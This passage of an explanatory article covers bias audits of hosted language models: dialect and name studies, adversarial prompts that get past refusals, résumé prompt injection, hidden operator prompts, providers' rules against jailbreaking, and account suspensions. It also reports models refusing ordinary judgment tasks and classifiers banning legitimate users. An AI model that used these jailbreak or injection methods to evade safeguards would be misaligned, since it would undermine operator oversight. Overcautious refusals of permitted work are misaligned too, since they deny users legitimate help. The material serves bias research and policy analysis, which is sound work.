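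These models are now old, but the dialect effect has persisted. In early 2026, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. All 19 were less likely to call someone hireable when a self-introduction was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. But when short biographies differed only in a name, all 19 rated people with black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. An audit that used only names to signal race would have missed the larger effect.

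However, dialect does not signal race alone. Employers may prefer standard English in an application for reasons unrelated to race, and a model may have learned that preference. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and garbled text and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain their results. Törnberg also used only 15 pairs of introductions. The three Gemini models gave usable answers to only 75% to 80% of the dialect questions, mainly because they refused to judge negative traits, and Törnberg excluded the missing answers.

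In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was larger when the models saw both versions together, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that comparisons bring out bias. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, but that work asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled a piece of writing. Safety training may cover questions about a group better than questions about labeled writing.

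### Personas and prompts that overcome refusals

Telling a model who it is, or who the user is, interferes more with its normal behavior. Apsel and Jones cite earlier studies in which models changed their answers in stereotyped ways after researchers assigned them different social identities. These results are hard to interpret because a model told to speak as a member of a group may be imitating a stereotype on request. Whether a persona is adversarial depends on its purpose. An employer might well tell a model to act as a recruiter, but the sociologist used role play to get past a refusal.

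In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open-weight models the same tasks with different user personas. The user either stated his race or nationality or wrote the instruction in a dialect. Stating that he was black raised the refusal rate, while writing in African American English or Singaporean English reduced it to almost zero. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak," although someone who writes in his own dialect is not attacking anything. They wrote the dialect instructions themselves, with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

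The most intrusive tests try to overcome a model's refusals. Himelstein and colleagues suppressed refusals inside the models rather than through prompts, and found bias in every model family they tested. Outside researchers testing a hosted model can only use prompts.

Suppose the sociologist picks 100 of her 700 refused questions at random, gets the model to answer them with an adversarial prompt, and finds that 30 of the answers are stereotyped. If the same proportion holds for all 700, that makes 210 stereotyped answers, plus the original 18. She now has a usable estimate of 22.8% instead of a range of 70 percentage points. But the estimate is valid only if the adversarial prompt uncovered the answers the model would have given had it not refused, and did not itself make them more stereotyped.

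### Hidden instructions and hidden text

Researchers may also want to know what an operator has told its model about race or sex. The standard example involves an image generator and predates the term "prompt injection." In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced steps against bias in the generator. Users soon discovered how one of these steps apparently worked. When they asked for pictures of written signs, some of the signs included words such as "black" and "female" that nobody had typed. A New Scientist report in the AI Incident Database describes the evidence that OpenAI was silently adding such words to some requests at random.

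The users exploited the same weakness as prompt injection, because the system had joined their words and the operator's into one text. They had not overridden any instruction, though, so this was not prompt injection in the full sense. Their discovery also concerned a remedy for bias rather than a bias itself. The objection in The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases* was that the added words made the pictures more diverse without changing the training data that had caused the problem.

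Hidden additions like these mean that an auditor no longer controls the whole input. If she counts the women in a generator's pictures of doctors, she measures the combined effect of the model and the added words. That is the right measurement for people who use the product, but it could mislead a business that builds on the same model without the added words.

Job applicants can themselves use adversarial prompts by hiding instructions to the screening software in their résumés. This is relevant to discrimination if the manipulation works better for one group than for another.

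Suppose a screening tool passes 40% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and the same hidden text raises these rates to 70% and 55%. An ordinary audit would find no difference between the groups, but the text helps group A twice as much. To detect this, a researcher would need four versions of each application, with and without the text for each group. She still would not learn which real applicants know about the trick, and unequal knowledge of it could produce a larger inequality than anything in the software.

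### Whether adversarial tests measure real bias

Defenders of adversarial tests argue that safeguards hide a model's dispositions without removing them. Bai and colleagues suspect that models that appear unbiased do so because their bias has not been measured. Tests using names and dialect support this view, since the same models can favor black applicants on one signal and penalize them on the other. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Aligned but Blind*. They found that safety training increased bias in the word task because it made models less likely to notice race when the context was ambiguous. A model that does not recognize "black" as a racial term is unlikely to apply what it learned about racial fairness.

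Critics reply that an artificial prompt can produce behavior that no ordinary user would encounter. Himelstein and colleagues partly share this worry, noting that prompts written to draw out bias may introduce biases of their own and that small changes in wording can alter the answers. The objection can also be raised against the word task, even though it doesn't attack the model. Few people ask a chatbot to label pleasant words "black" or "white," and both labels have meanings unrelated to race. Bai and colleagues found less bias when they used African family names instead of the word "black," so some of the effect may come from associations with the color.

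It is also unclear whether a stereotyped pairing amounts to an endorsement. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings when asked a follow-up question. However, when Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers, it largely failed to detect bias. Whether a model recognizes a stereotype evidently depends on how someone asks, a problem the indirect tasks were supposed to avoid.

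Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how often users receive biased treatment in ordinary use with how biased the model is when its safeguards are disabled or bypassed. In the sociologist's example, 1.8% is the correct rate of stereotyped answers for users who ask her direct questions, because a refusal contains no stereotyped answer. The 22.8% is an estimate of the rate if the model stopped refusing.

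A high rate of biased answers under attack may add very little to bias in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers to 2% of normal requests and 40% of jailbreak prompts, and one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak. The overall rate is then 2.04%. The 40% becomes important if the safeguards fail for another reason, such as a business removing a filter or an update weakening the training. Safeguards may also fail for people who are not attacking the model, as they did when Haq and Saldías wrote in dialect, and the bias seen under attack then becomes part of the bias in ordinary use.

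| Kind of test | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, with refusals counted by group | Users who ask these questions get unequal answers or unequal refusals | The model would be fair if it answered everything |
| Realistic decision with an indirect signal, such as dialect | The model treats the groups differently in this task | It does so in other tasks or for other signals |
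| Word association | The model links a group with a stereotype | It makes discriminatory decisions in practice |
| Prompt that overcomes refusals | The model can produce biased answers when safeguards fail | Ordinary users often receive such answers |
| Prompt that reveals hidden instructions | The operator adds certain words or rules | The additions make the product fairer or less fair |

The critics' objection is partly testable. The sociologist could use her adversarial prompt on the 300 questions the model had already answered without it. If the share of stereotyped answers stayed near 6%, she would have some reason to trust the prompt's results on the other 700. If it jumped to 25%, the prompt would be producing much of the bias itself. Himelstein and colleagues ran a comparable check of their own method on one model, and the model's scores on a standard bias benchmark remained largely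 stable. The sociologist should also use the same adversarial wording for every group. She could then attribute a difference between groups to the group rather than the wording, though the size of the difference might not carry over to ordinary use.

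## What the terms of use forbid

The leading AI providers do not mention bias research in their usage policies. Whether a study breaks the rules depends on how the researcher accesses the model, words the prompts and uses the answers. An ordinary résumé audit through a paid API is probably allowed, but jailbreaking a model without permission is against the rules at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok chatbot.

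### The documents and their dates

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August 14. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed on December 17, 2024, is the oldest of the four.

A researcher also accepts terms of service, which differ between consumers and businesses. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated October 27, cover people who use Grok itself. Customers who connect their own software to its models through a programming interface, or API, accept an enterprise contract instead. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise do not cover business customers, who have a separate contract. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers'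 terms as of November 2025 and found that Google's users had trouble telling whether the Gemini API terms, the broader API terms or the generative AI policy applied to them.

Their comparison included the Chinese provider DeepSeek, whose list of forbidden uses was short and loosely organized. DeepSeek banned hateful behavior, impersonation, attacks on computer systems and abuse of its platform, and it required legal disputes to be settled in Hangzhou. It was the only one of the five providers with no special requirements for high-stakes decisions such as hiring. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the image generator Midjourney's bans on automated tools, reverse engineering and competing products.

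The usage policies of the other four companies compare as follows:

| Type of clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden; exceptions for approved partners | Forbidden without prior authorization | Forbidden; possible exceptions for science | Forbidden without written consent or a place on an official red team |
| Hateful or discriminatory content | Harassment and hate-based violence | Hateful behavior and discriminatory practices | Content that facilitates hate speech | No general clause |
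| Automated use | Spam only | Automated account creation and "spammy behavior" | Spam only | Unauthorized bots and scripts; evading rate limits |
| False identity or multiple accounts | Deceit and impersonation | Fake personas that mislead; extra accounts that evade detection or guardrails | Impersonation meant to deceive | Fake accounts; fabricated identities |
| Extracting hidden parts of the system | "Protected reasoning" | No separate clause | No separate clause | Reverse engineering |
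| Training on the answers | Forbidden for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Forbidden for any AI model without authorization | No clause in this policy | Forbidden for competing models |

### Bypassing safeguards

The four companies define this offense differently. Anthropic forbids users to intentionally "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" without its authorization. One of its examples is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)." Because the clause covers only intentional acts, a researcher who triggers a filter by accident has not violated the clause.

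SpaceXSI bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" without mentioning intent or harmful outputs. It does not define adversarial prompting, which could be read broadly to cover any question designed to expose a fault in the model, including an indirect test such as word association. But the clause belongs to a list of "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities," which favors a narrower reading. Members of an official red team are exempt, as is anyone with "official written consent." An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing," so an employee's informal approval might once have been enough.

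OpenAI bans both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing." The second ban is potentially much broader, because a tester can breach it without circumventing any safeguard. If safety includes fairness, an uninvited bias audit is a breach even when every prompt is innocuous. But OpenAI also allows customers to use its models for "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking." This permission appears among the rules on training other models and applies only "within these boundaries," so it may not override the ban on safety testing. The ban and the permission are most consistent if safety testing means probing for dangerous behavior and evaluation means measuring how a model performs, including its bias. This interpretation is reasonable, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

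Google bans content that helps people circumvent its safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies." It is also the most accommodating toward research, since it may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations," or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced this language, mentions academic uses as possible exceptions. But the policy doesn't commit Google to granting exceptions or explain how to request one, so a researcher could cite the provision if Google objected to her study but couldn't rely on it beforehand.

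### Offensive content and judgments about people

Anthropic forbids users to "engage in or promote discriminatory practices or behaviors" based on traits such as race, caste or disability. Google forbids content that facilitates hatred or hate speech. An auditor who records that a model gave black applicants lower scores is neither promoting discrimination nor facilitating hatred. She may still generate offensive text during the audit, and Anthropic's clause has no exception for research.

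Other clauses seem to be aimed at employers and governments but could unintentionally cover an audit. OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by their personal traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes." Keita and colleagues asked models to do something very similar when they tested whether the models could recognize an applicant's group from a résumé. Anthropic forbids users to rate individuals' trustworthiness without notice or consent, and Arnold and colleagues had models rate the reliability of participants whose race they described. Anthropic also bans using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, and the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues had models make similar decisions in hypothetical trials.

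These clauses protect real people, and studies of invented applicants or hypothetical trials don't violate anyone's privacy or lead to anyone's conviction. The dialect study comes closer to what they forbid, because its tweets came from real writers and the models assigned traits to them. Davidson and colleagues raise the same concern about social science more generally. Researchers who study personality or emotion often work with text from real people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict inferences of this kind.

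### Automation, accounts and use of the answers

Using software to send a large audit's prompts may itself break a rule. SpaceXSI bars access by "unauthorized automated or non-human means," and separately forbids customers to circumvent rate limits, which cap how much an account can send. The word "unauthorized" leaves room for the API, which exists so that software can send requests. Midjourney's ban, as ConductAtlas quotes it, has no such qualification and covers any automated tool that generates images through the service. An auditor who wanted to count the women in 1,000 Midjourney pictures of doctors would have to enter the requests by hand.

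Anthropic forbids customers to create several accounts in order to send "identical or similar inputs that otherwise violate our Usage Policy." The word "otherwise" means that repetition alone is not an offense, so paired résumés, which are nearly identical by design, do not in themselves break this rule. SpaceXSI requires accurate registration details, which would prevent a researcher from registering under invented names to test whether a chatbot treats a user called Emily differently from one called Lakisha. It also forbids customers to share an account, so a research team could not use one login.

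None of the four usage policies mentions hidden system prompts. SpaceXSI forbids reverse engineering and attempts to obtain its systems' source code. OpenAI forbids extracting "protected reasoning," which apparently means the hidden working a model produces before its answer. In 2022, people discovered hidden words in DALL·E 2's prompts by asking for pictures of signs. It is unclear whether a similar request would break any of these clauses today. A prompt that tricks a model into reciting instructions it is supposed to keep secret would more plausibly count as bypassing a restriction.

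Researchers can also break the rules after the test is over. Anthropic forbids users to train any AI model on its models' answers without authorization, even one that doesn't compete with its own. If the sociologist used Claude's answers to train a small program that separates refusals from replies, she would break this rule as written. OpenAI restricts only the training of models intended to replace its own, but its restriction covers scores, labels and rankings, as well as answers collected during an evaluation. Publishing an audit's data probably does not count as supplying it for training, but giving the data to a rival developer to help correct bias in that developer's model might. Google's general terms also forbid using its AI's output to train models, according to ConductAtlas.

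### The right to suspend and Anthropic's October changes

A researcher who breaks no specific clause can still lose her account. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. SpaceXSI may suspend a customer for any reason, or for "no reason where permitted by applicable law." Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes a more gradual process. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and, if they are repeated, may restrict use of its AI products or the whole Google account.

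Anthropic lowered its threshold for action in the policy it published on October 8, 2026, which took effect on November 12. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new text with the old and found that this change was substantive. Since September 2025 the company had reserved the right to act if it learned that a customer had violated the policy, and it may now act if it suspects that a customer "may have violated" it. Besides throttling, suspension and termination, the new text allows two milder measures, a warning and a limit on use.

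This matters to auditors because thousands of nearly identical messages about applicants' race can look suspicious even when the audit is legitimate. Anthropic can now suspend an auditor's account before establishing a violation, which the old wording did not allow, though it could also begin with a warning.

A second change helps researchers. Under the old policy, Anthropic might block answers "when inputs violate our Usage Policy," as Rijo quotes it, which could suggest that a blocked prompt was a violation. Under the new wording, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy." The sessions that a safety filter blocked when Arnold and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore not be enough to show that the researchers had violated the policy.

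The revision also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models." This could worry a researcher who sends a model hundreds of bigoted messages to see how it responds. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company's announcement as exempting "model testing and research." The exemption does not appear in the policy, but a researcher could argue that cruelty with a scientific purpose is not "needless."

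Anthropic also rewrote its rules for high-risk uses, and the new list includes screening, ranking and rejecting job candidates. An employer who uses Claude for these tasks must have a qualified person review each recommendation and tell applicants that AI was involved. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited such duties to outputs that consumers see, but the new rules apply them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports that Anthropic considers the duties unchanged and has only specified when they apply.

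### Five research designs

Suppose the sociologist sends her 2,000 invented résumés to a model through a paid API and asks whether to interview each candidate. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's usage policy forbids this. She bypasses no safeguard and uses the API for its intended purpose. The rules on hiring do not prevent it either, because she makes no decision about a real person. Anthropic explicitly excludes from its rules internal research and analysis that does not produce the final recommendation, and Google restricts only automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights. If she used real people's résumés, she would also have to comply with the privacy clauses.

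OpenAI very probably permits the same audit, since it allows model evaluation, though its ban on unsolicited safety testing leaves some doubt. Permission is less certain at SpaceXSI, which forbids customers to fabricate "documents, records, identities, credentials," whether or not anyone is deceived. Read literally, the clause covers every invented résumé and even characters in novels. But SpaceXSI lists it under harmful and abusive activity, so it is presumably meant to prevent forgery.

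The restrictions that Davidson and colleagues discuss concern inferring emotions, profiling people and deceiving them. A study of video interviews might need to do some of these things, but an audit like this one, which asks a yes-or-no question about an invented résumé, does not. Their conclusion that the terms of some models currently block academic tests of AI in sensitive areas such as job interviews is therefore too broad for this kind of audit.

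Now suppose she runs the same audit on a consumer chatbot, using a script that pastes in each résumé and copies the answer. She may prefer the chatbot in order to test the finished product. SpaceXSI clearly forbids the script unless she has authorization. The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no general ban on scripts, so whether she may use one depends on their consumer terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover business customers, forbid extracting data except as the APIs permit. This suggests the company wants automated research to go through the API.

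She could avoid the problem by entering the résumés herself. At one minute each, 2,000 would take about 33 hours, which is tedious but feasible. The larger design with three wordings and five repetitions would take 500 hours. If she opened extra accounts to get around a message limit, she would breach SpaceXSI's rule on rate limits, even though the study would otherwise be permissible.

Her third study measures refusals by asking the 1,000 direct questions that invite stereotypes. It is unclear whether the terms allow this, although she has a good case at Anthropic and Google. She accepts every refusal, so she doesn't bypass any safeguards, and Anthropic does not treat a block as proof of a violation. The content of the answers is a greater risk. A question about which nationality is more honest is unlikely to count as hate speech, but a request for a racist joke might, even if she only wants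 to know whether the model refuses. Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains that automated systems scan API traffic for hate speech and that staff may review a project with consistently suspicious activity. If they reviewed hers, the scientific exception would be her best defense.

OpenAI has no general clause against stereotypes, but its ban on unsolicited safety testing fits this study better than it fits the résumé audit, because the researcher is deliberately testing when the model's safeguards respond. Calling the study an evaluation might not exempt it from the ban.

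In the fourth design, she uses a jailbreak to make the model answer questions it has refused. All four companies clearly forbid this without permission. Anthropic's clause covers any intentional bypassing of guardrails and mentions "harmful outputs" only as an example, so it would still apply if she argued that a score of six out of ten harms nobody. None of the four policies automatically exempts good-faith research. Anthropic invites users to report biased answers by email, but that is not permission to obtain them with a jailbreak. Its policy names verification programs through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, but these are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Davidson and colleagues also consider tests that breach guardrails to be prohibited, despite their importance.

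Jailbreaking only 100 of the 700 refused questions, as she plans, would reduce the chance that anyone notices, but the first successful attempt would already break the rule. It is less clear when rewording a question becomes a jailbreak. If the model declines to score an applicant and she asks for a list of strengths and weaknesses instead, she has probably just asked a different question. If she claims that the applicant is a character in a novel to get the score the model refused to give, she is trying to bypass the refusal. The policies give no guidance on the many cases in between.

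In the fifth design, instead of using her own account, she sends fictitious applications to a real employer whose software uses a language model to screen candidates. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits inputs to its services, including "end users of products or services integrating Claude." An applicant who uploads a résumé may be such a user, although she has never agreed to the policy and may not know it exists. Employers have to tell applicants that AI was involved, but do not have to name Claude or Anthropic. It is therefore unclear whether the policy binds her.

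Even if it does, a fictitious application without hidden text does not clearly violate it. The case against her is stronger if she has Claude write the applications, because she is then undoubtedly a customer. Anthropic forbids users from creating falsified employment records or circumventing the terms of other platforms, and a recruitment website may well require truthful information. OpenAI bans deceit, and SpaceXSI's ban on fabricated identities is more relevant here than in the first design, because a real recruiter might believe the application. If she writes the applications without AI, the rules of the employer or the recruitment website are the main concern. Bertrand and Mullainathan were not subject to a website's terms because they answered newspaper advertisements.

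Hidden text makes the application a prompt injection, which Anthropic and SpaceXSI forbid by name. If their policies apply to her, she needs permission from the company whose model reads the résumé, and she should also have the employer's permission. Anthropic's rules on attacking computer systems make an exception for security testing that the system's owner has authorized, but its separate rule on jailbreaking and prompt injection requires authorization from Anthropic itself.

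She could instead build her own copy of the screening tool on an API account and send the altered résumés to that. No employer would receive a false application, and the hidden text would override only instructions she had written. Anthropic's clause protects guardrails "established within our products," so an experiment on her own instructions may fall outside it. SpaceXSI's ban on prompt injection has no such limit, so read literally, it would forbid her to test her own tool.

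## How accounts are suspended and what it does to research

AI providers enforce their rules mainly with automated systems that flag suspicious activity. Staff review some of it, and the provider may then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Violations can therefore go unpunished, and researchers who broke no rule can lose their accounts. Providers have suspended people for research on copyright and for security work on a television, but there appears to be no public record of a suspension for an audit that tested only for discrimination.

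### From a flag to a closed account

Anthropic's detection systems are versions of its own model, Claude, instructed or specially trained to recognize particular violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that several of them can monitor a conversation at once, each looking for a different type of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists a wider range of tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that matches uploads against known illegal files. OpenAI also acts on reports from users.

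It is less clear how often a person checks the result. OpenAI says its team "may review flagged content." Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) goes further and says that trained staff assess each flagged account in context, including the user's behavior over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. But that statement is about violence, and OpenAI may not give the same attention to an account flagged for evading a filter.

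After a flag, OpenAI may issue a warning, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. Its help page lists attempts to bypass safeguards and "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns" among the reasons for a warning, but OpenAI doesn't promise to send one before closing an account. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes bans as a response to "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. In cases of violence, at least, OpenAI can extend a ban to the person's other accounts. If it did the same to a researcher, a ban over one experiment could stop all her other work with its models.

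Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* gives three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. The word "repeated" is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who makes one mistake, but the policy that took effect in November lets Anthropic act on suspicion alone.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Once it has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, it typically lets the customer explain or fix the problem before suspending access. An auditor could use that opportunity to describe her experiment while she still has an account.

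OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal after a ban. OpenAI asks them to explain why the decision was a mistake and does not guarantee that a review will restore the account. Anthropic's users log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Users on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans can also export their data after a ban for violating the usage policy, so researchers on those plans can keep the conversations they have already collected. Appeals used to be less common. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

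### Why a bias test can look like abuse

An audit attracts attention partly because it is large. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 20 messages a day would receive a false flag about once every 50 days. The sociologist's larger design, with its 30,000 requests, would produce about 30 false flags, perhaps within a day. She would look like a persistent offender to a provider that counts flags per account, but like any other user to one that calculates the share of messages flagged.

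The false flags would probably not be spread evenly across her résumés. If one sentence in her template resembles something forbidden, the classifier may flag every résumé that contains it. Thirty false flags is only an average, so she might get none or thousands.

The subject matter adds to the risk. *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4* points out that moderation models tend to wrongly flag text about marginalized groups as hateful or toxic. In a paired test, one half of each pair may therefore be more likely to trigger the filter. Arnold and colleagues found such a gap with Claude Fable 5.1, whose safety filter blocked more sessions about black participants than about white ones. This is a finding for an auditor, but it also means that a researcher who studies race may collect more flags than one who runs the same experiment on graduates of two universities.

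Ordinary résumés may also lead to an account being closed. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs attacking computer systems with the owners' permission. OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse" and rejected an appeal. The recruiter blames the résumés, but the story is unverified, and users cannot see what triggered a classifier. If the recruiter is right, an audit using résumés from the same occupation could lead to a ban even if it included no adversarial prompts.

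When the sociologist does use a jailbreak, a flag is correct because she has broken the rule. But a user who wants racist jokes and a researcher who counts how often a model produces them may send identical requests. A human reviewer looking at the whole account would have a better chance of telling them apart, since the researcher's requests would come in matched sets differing only in the group named.

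### How many accounts providers ban

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's count for late 2024 and the figures for both halves of 2025. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign about account bans that quotes Anthropic's data.

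| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

An appeal in 2026 was about three times as likely to succeed as one in late 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them, or people with stronger cases may have appealed. The totals alone do not show which of these happened.

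They also don't show how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in that half-year. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the share would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The lower figure assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and won, which is hardly credible. The higher one is probably too high if reviewers decide appeals correctly, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But if reviewers reject good appeals, as the recruiter believes happened in their case, even 10.6% could be too low.

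The figures are of limited use to an auditor estimating her own risk, because they cover every ground for a ban, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic does not report bans of researchers separately. Many of the 11.4 million accounts may have been opened in bulk, in which case the total would greatly exaggerate the risk to an ordinary customer.

OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* gives the number of government requests for data and of child-safety reports, but no overall total of bans or appeals. It also releases moderation data for the European Union, but the number of "suspensions" in those data is not the number of people who lost access. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, warnings are included under suspensions of service, and two actions against the same piece of content are counted separately.

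### Suspensions on record

The best-documented research case concerns copyright. In 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published evidence that the image generator Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem." According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account during this work without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Southen co-wrote the Longpre paper, so this is partly his own account of the dispute.

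Longpre and colleagues also accuse Midjourney of changing its terms to deter such research. They quote a clause, from terms they date to 2023, in which Midjourney threatens to "collect that money" from users who knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and cost the company money. The clause does not mention research, but someone who deliberately prompts a generator to reproduce film stills, to prove that it can, might reasonably fear that the clause applies to them. The U.S. Copyright Office later considered suspensions over copied images when it ruled on an exemption for AI bias research.

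The Register reported that Baidu suspended accounts during academic testing of its chatbot, Ernie. In 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who asked its o1 model about its reasoning, which OpenAI wanted to keep hidden. The company's current policy forbids extracting "protected reasoning." A bias researcher might well want to read that reasoning, for example to see whether a model mentions an applicant's race before rejecting her.

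A more recent case ended in an apology. On October 23, 2026, a security researcher who uses the name log4j announced that OpenAI had banned him for "cyber abuse." He had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reverse engineer his own Samsung television, which means studying the finished product to work out how its software functions. He said he had never used OpenAI's services to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The ban cost him about $500 in credit.

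Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported for 404 Media on November 10 that other Codex users had also received warnings or restrictions after similar work. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) traced the first complaint of a ban to October 12 and described a developer who received a "cyber abuse" warning after using Codex to check the security of their own code. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals, but not bans.

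Koebler attributes the restrictions to big AI companies protecting other big companies, whose customers had begun to replace the software on their devices. On October 26, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni instead called the blocks "mostly accidental" and a result of "difficult decision boundaries," and wrote that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex.

The outcome supports Gogineni, at least for log4j. 凤凰网's Chinese report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) describes an email that log4j posted on November 3, in which OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" his account and restored it. The evidence for the apology is his own screenshot. Eleven days is fairly quick, but log4j had a public following and his complaint had caused an outcry. A graduate student with an unexplained ban might not get the same attention.

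Some suspensions are unrelated to anything the user did. In a forum thread titled *Account Deactivated*, an apparent member of OpenAI's support staff acknowledged that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts. A researcher who loses access during a sensitive study may mistakenly assume that the study caused it.

The copyright, reasoning and television cases did not concern bias. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so some could have involved bias studies. Still, several teams have published large audits of hosted models, some with tens of thousands of requests to each model, and none is known to have lost an account over one. This suggests that the risk from ordinary paired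 testing is low. It is weaker evidence about the risk from jailbreaks, because the published résumé audits did not need them.

### What an interruption does to an audit

A temporary suspension can still ruin an experiment. Suppose the provider suspends the sociologist's account after she has sent 1,200 of her 2,000 résumés. If she sent all the group A versions first, she has only 200 complete pairs. With the same proportions as in her full audit, the model would favor A in 18 of them and B in 10. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of about 0.13, so she could no longer report a significant difference.

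If she instead sent the two versions of each résumé one after the other, she would have 600 complete pairs. The model would favor A in 54 and B in 30, for a p-value of about 0.009, so her finding would still be statistically significant. Sending the pairs together also means that if the provider updates the model during the audit, both versions of nearly every résumé will still have gone to the same model.

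Even if the researcher gets her account back, the provider may have changed the model or its filters during a suspension as long as log4j's, so the remaining 400 pairs might not be comparable with the first 600. The safest course would be to start again, which would bring her total to 3,200 requests instead of 2,000.

Unannounced restrictions are harder to deal with. On its moderation page, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" a user of an enforcement action. Suppose a provider responded to a flag by applying a stricter filter to the sociologist's account without telling her. The refusal rate would rise partway through her study, and she would attribute the change to the model. If the filter also over-flagged text about one group, she would find a difference in treatment that other customers did not experience.

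She can partly guard against this by repeating a fixed set of neutral requests throughout the audit. If the answers change, something about the service has changed, although she will not know whether the change affects everyone or only her.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people do not carry out or publish research because they fear the consequences. It is hard to measure because an abandoned study leaves no publication to count. Longpre and colleagues offer direct testimony from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI systems.

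Researchers say the fear of suspension changes how people work. Some wait until others have tried a method without being punished, then copy it closely. Some choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or test text instead of more provocative images. Others share their findings only with close contacts because they do not know what a company will tolerate, which makes the work harder to reproduce. Losing an account is a serious threat because researchers often need the same account for other projects.

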